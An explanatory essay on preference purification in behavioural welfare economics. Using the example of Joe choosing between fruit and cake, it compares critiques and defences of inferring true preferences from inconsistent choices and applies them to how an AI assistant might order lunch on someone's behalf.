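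Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about health and appearance, but also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. But if he had been short of money in the cafeteria and had to settle for the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that instead. He has the same considerations in mind both times but weighs them differently. Anyone who sides with Joe at the mirror has to explain why he reasons correctly there and incorrectly at the counter. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when he gives it.

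They also doubt that an experiment can be free of bias. A researcher could ask people to choose between two options or to say how much money each is worth to them. Both methods seem fair, but for some pairs they systematically give opposite rankings.

The reply works for Joe as described, who moves between two settled outlooks, but less well for someone who regrets the cake in every situation except at the counter. Whether a real person is more like Joe or the second person is partly an empirical question, which a learner could investigate by asking them at different times and in different moods. The wider dispute continues in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), where Fumagalli counts the inner rational agent objection among the most influential against the theories he defends, and tries to answer it.

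### Coherence in place of an inner reasoner

A later defence of purification accepts that there is no inner agent. It defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of the person whose beliefs, intentions and preferences are coherent, and who otherwise differs from the real person as little as possible. This definition doesn't require a hidden process that produces consistent preferences. A friend could make Joe more coherent by pointing out his inconsistencies, whether or not his mind contained such a process.

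One rule of coherence between means and ends is that if you intend to achieve something, and believe that it requires a step that is up to you, you should intend to take that step. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that he can choose either. If he intends to take the cake, he breaks the rule. Intending to take the fruit instead would make him coherent, so his purified preference is for fruit.

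But why should the preferences of an imaginary Joe matter to the real one? The defence is that preferences are only evidence of what makes a person's life go well, and that those of a coherent mind are better evidence than those of a muddled one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related argument against treating human preferences as the basis for deciding what AI systems should do.

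A harder problem is that Joe could also become coherent with a single change by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which would make cake his purified preference. The defence breaks the tie by relying on the common view that health is generally good for people. This view wouldn't override the preference of a coherent person who consistently chose cake. But it comes from outside Joe's attitudes, so it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

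Supporters of this defence also have to explain what "as little as possible" means. If someone stops believing that the solar system has fewer than nine planets, do they also lose the belief that it has fewer than 11, and does that count as one change or two? Supporters think we can answer such questions well enough in particular cases. A bigger difficulty is that Joe may not be incoherent. Few people believe that staying healthy requires refusing every slice of cake. If Joe thinks an occasional slice is fine, he breaks no rule about means and ends by having one today, so we can't call either choice a mistake on grounds of coherence.

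### Four requirements on welfare

Lecouteux, one of the three critics, and Ivan Mitrouchev later set out four requirements that economists assume are met when they infer welfare from choices (*Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, 2023). They use "context" to mean anything that influences a choice but the economist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the position of a dish on the counter.

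| Requirement | What it demands | What it implies for Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option that a person chooses in every context is better for them, and one that they never choose can't be better | Either food could be better, because he chooses each in some context |
| Choice context-independence | The person makes the same choice in every context | False, because he switches with the display |
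| Normative context-independence | Context doesn't affect which option is better for the person | One food is better for him wherever it is |
| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, whatever the person chooses is better for them | Cake is better when it is in front, and fruit is better when it is in front |

The first two requirements together imply the others. If Joe always took the fruit, normative individualism would imply that fruit was better for him in every context. That ranking would never change and would always match his choice. Economists could then accept all four requirements without asking which one justified their conclusion.

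When the display changes Joe's choice, the second requirement fails and the last two contradict each other. Consumer sovereignty implies that the better food changes with the display, which normative context-independence rules out. The first requirement allows either food to be better, so it doesn't settle which one is.

The same clash arises in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when the researchers described it as 400 people dying. If someone's choice would change with the wording, an economist has to decide whether the wording also changes which programme is better. If it doesn't, the economist has to decide whether the cautious choice or the risky one was the mistake.

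In 2022 the two economists called an earlier version, *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, an impossibility result. The contradiction takes only a few lines to prove, but their broader conclusion, that there may be no general way to infer true preferences from inconsistent choices, depends on the argument that nothing justifies assuming a ranking that ignores context. Bernheim's approach avoids the contradiction by ranking two options only when all the choices that deserve deference agree, so it might not rank Joe's lunch options.

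### What an assistant would order for Joe

Suppose an AI assistant has to order Joe's lunch. In the past, Joe took the fruit 80% of the time on days when it was in front and 40% of the time on days when the cake was in front. Whether the assistant should order fruit or cake depends on what counts as a true preference.

The true preference might be a fact to discover, in which case the assistant would estimate the effect of the display and remove it. Under the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, fruit seems to be worth ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, more than cake when the fruit is in front, and about 0.4 less when the cake is in front. If being in front adds the same amount to the value of either food, that amount is about 0.9. Without it, fruit is worth about 0.5 more than cake, so the assistant should order fruit.

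But perhaps Joe usually forgets how much he enjoys cake and judges it correctly only when it is in front of him. Then the assistant should trust his choices on those days and order cake. Both explanations fit the record. More evidence might reveal Joe's true preference if he has one, but if Infante and colleagues are right, he may not.

Another possibility is to construct a preference by following stated rules, as Armstrong proposed in a 2019 research agenda. The machine would do most of the inference, but people would have to give it the right assumptions, definitions and method of combining what it found (Future of Life Institute, 2019). Armstrong starts from "partial preferences", which are comparisons people make in their heads between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being slim or not. Treating these comparisons as preferences is an explicit normative assumption. The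 approach also relies on what happens inside the person, so the theorem about behaviour doesn't rule it out.

The machine groups similar partial preferences, weights each group by how strongly the person holds those preferences, and adds the groups up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be less greedy, can change these weights. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes the machine as working from the highest level down and updating its procedure after each level.

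Suppose, with made-up weights, that health counts for 3 and appearance for 1 in favour of fruit, and enjoyment counts for 5 in favour of cake. Cake wins by 5 to 4. If Joe also wishes he cared more about his health, and this wish raises health's weight by half, fruit wins by 5.5 to 5. The assistant orders fruit without needing to assume that Joe preferred it all along. When a reader remarked that such a procedure leaves no "actual preferences" to check the result against, Armstrong replied that this was one reason he wrote of synthesising preferences rather than learning them.

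Infante and colleagues would accept something similar, which they call "regularisation". An economist whose model gives every job seeker one home has to assign an address to people who have two homes or none, but nobody would think this shows where those people really live. A doctor could likewise reconcile a patient's conflicting answers to make a decision, without believing that the reconciled version was in the patient's mind.

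But Joe's weights may differ between the counter and the mirror. Armstrong would use Joe's preferences at roughly one moment and ask only short questions that don't put him in an unusual state of mind. Another moment could produce a different answer. Armstrong acknowledges that there are many ways to carry out the synthesis and hopes the differences won't matter much, as long as every version avoids disaster. That standard is reasonable for lunch, where neither answer is disastrous, but less comforting for a choice between two treatments that would lead to very different lives.

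A third approach leaves the decision to Joe. The assistant tells him that the display affects what he eats and asks which choice he endorses. As the experiments on revised choices showed, the way it asks can affect his answer. It could try to ask under ideal conditions, with full information, no pressure and plenty of time. But *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that favouring these conditions is itself a preference about how to form preferences. Joe, for example, might think he judges food best when he is hungry.

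*The view from Manywhere* (2024) counts a situation as better if people are aware of more of the contexts in which they could face the same choice, rather than choosing one ideal setting. The assistant could describe to Joe, when he is at the mirror, how he felt at the counter, and vice versa. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, add that we shouldn't automatically defer to a choice if the person doesn't know about some irrelevant influence on it. Knowing about the influence isn't enough to justify deferring either, because people can see exactly what tempts them and still give in.

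If Joe endorses fruit at both the mirror and the counter, the assistant has good reason to order it. *Which Option is Best for Me*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, suggests judging such cases by whether a person's choices over time express a commitment, rather than by a single lunch. The proposal covers only people who acknowledge a problem with self-control. If Joe endorses fruit at the mirror and cake at the counter, even after hearing about both, reflection has not settled which he prefers.

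The last approach is the opportunity criterion, which Sugden set out in 2004. Under it, what matters is that people have the opportunity to choose, whether or not their choices are consistent, so there is no need to purify their preferences. Sugden sees Joe as responsible for all his choices, including those he later regrets. The assistant would therefore make sure that both foods were available and bring him whichever he asked for that day, rather than order on his behalf.

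This avoids deciding which Joe is right, but it doesn't make the assistant neutral, because a menu has to list something first. Infante and colleagues think the problem looks different if we stop imagining a planner who arranges the counter for other people's good. Citizens who know that context affects their choices might still want public officials to respect those choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that the criterion gives little guidance about addiction or manipulation. A baker who puts the best cakes in the window seems to be doing nothing wrong, but a supermarket that pumps in a scent to change shoppers' moods may be. If every choice counts equally, it is hard to explain the difference.

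### Where the clear cases end

Some choices are still clearly mistakes. Suppose someone is about to drink poison that they think is water. An assistant following any of the four approaches would warn them. Someone who looks for true preferences would point to the false belief. Armstrong's procedure would serve the wish for a drink of water, not the mistaken way of satisfying it. The person would endorse the warning on reflection, and a warning takes away no opportunity to choose. Calling the choice a mistake assumes that the person doesn't want to die, but nobody in this debate disputes that.

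Infante and colleagues themselves accept a less dramatic example. In some energy markets, several companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. It is reasonable to call this a mistake because the offers can be ranked by price, without weighing one good against another. No such ranking exists for a mug and money, or for an apple and a Mars bar.

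A desire can also be unwise without being a mistake in this sense. Infante and colleagues mention a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent may well be acting for the child's good, but the child really does want the chocolate and would enjoy it.

Like Bernheim, an LSE blog post on welfare economics argues that conflicting choices may not involve a mistake if there is no specific reason, such as a false belief, to suspect one. Oliver (2024) goes further in *On choice inconsistency*, arguing that a planner can't understand all the desires behind a person's choices and so can't tell which of two inconsistent choices is wrong.

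That goes too far for the poison and the electricity, where nobody needs to understand all of a person's desires. A case is clear when a person is wrong about a fact or fails to carry out an aim they hold in every context. For example, a student expects four weeks of writing to take two, or a visitor to London looks the wrong way before crossing. Cases stop being clear when a change of context alters how much the person cares about each thing.

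Smoking can fall on either side. A smoker who believes that cigarettes are harmless is mistaken about a fact. One who knows the risks and always wants to quit except when a cigarette is within reach is close to a clear case, though Sugden's criterion would still leave the choice to the smoker. One who wants to quit on some days and is content to smoke on others is more like Joe.

Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, we may learn little from it about what else they want. An assistant could move Joe to a cheaper tariff for the same electricity, knowing only that he would rather pay less. That would not justify turning down his heating, because how much he values a warm room may depend on whether he is thinking about the cold or the bill.
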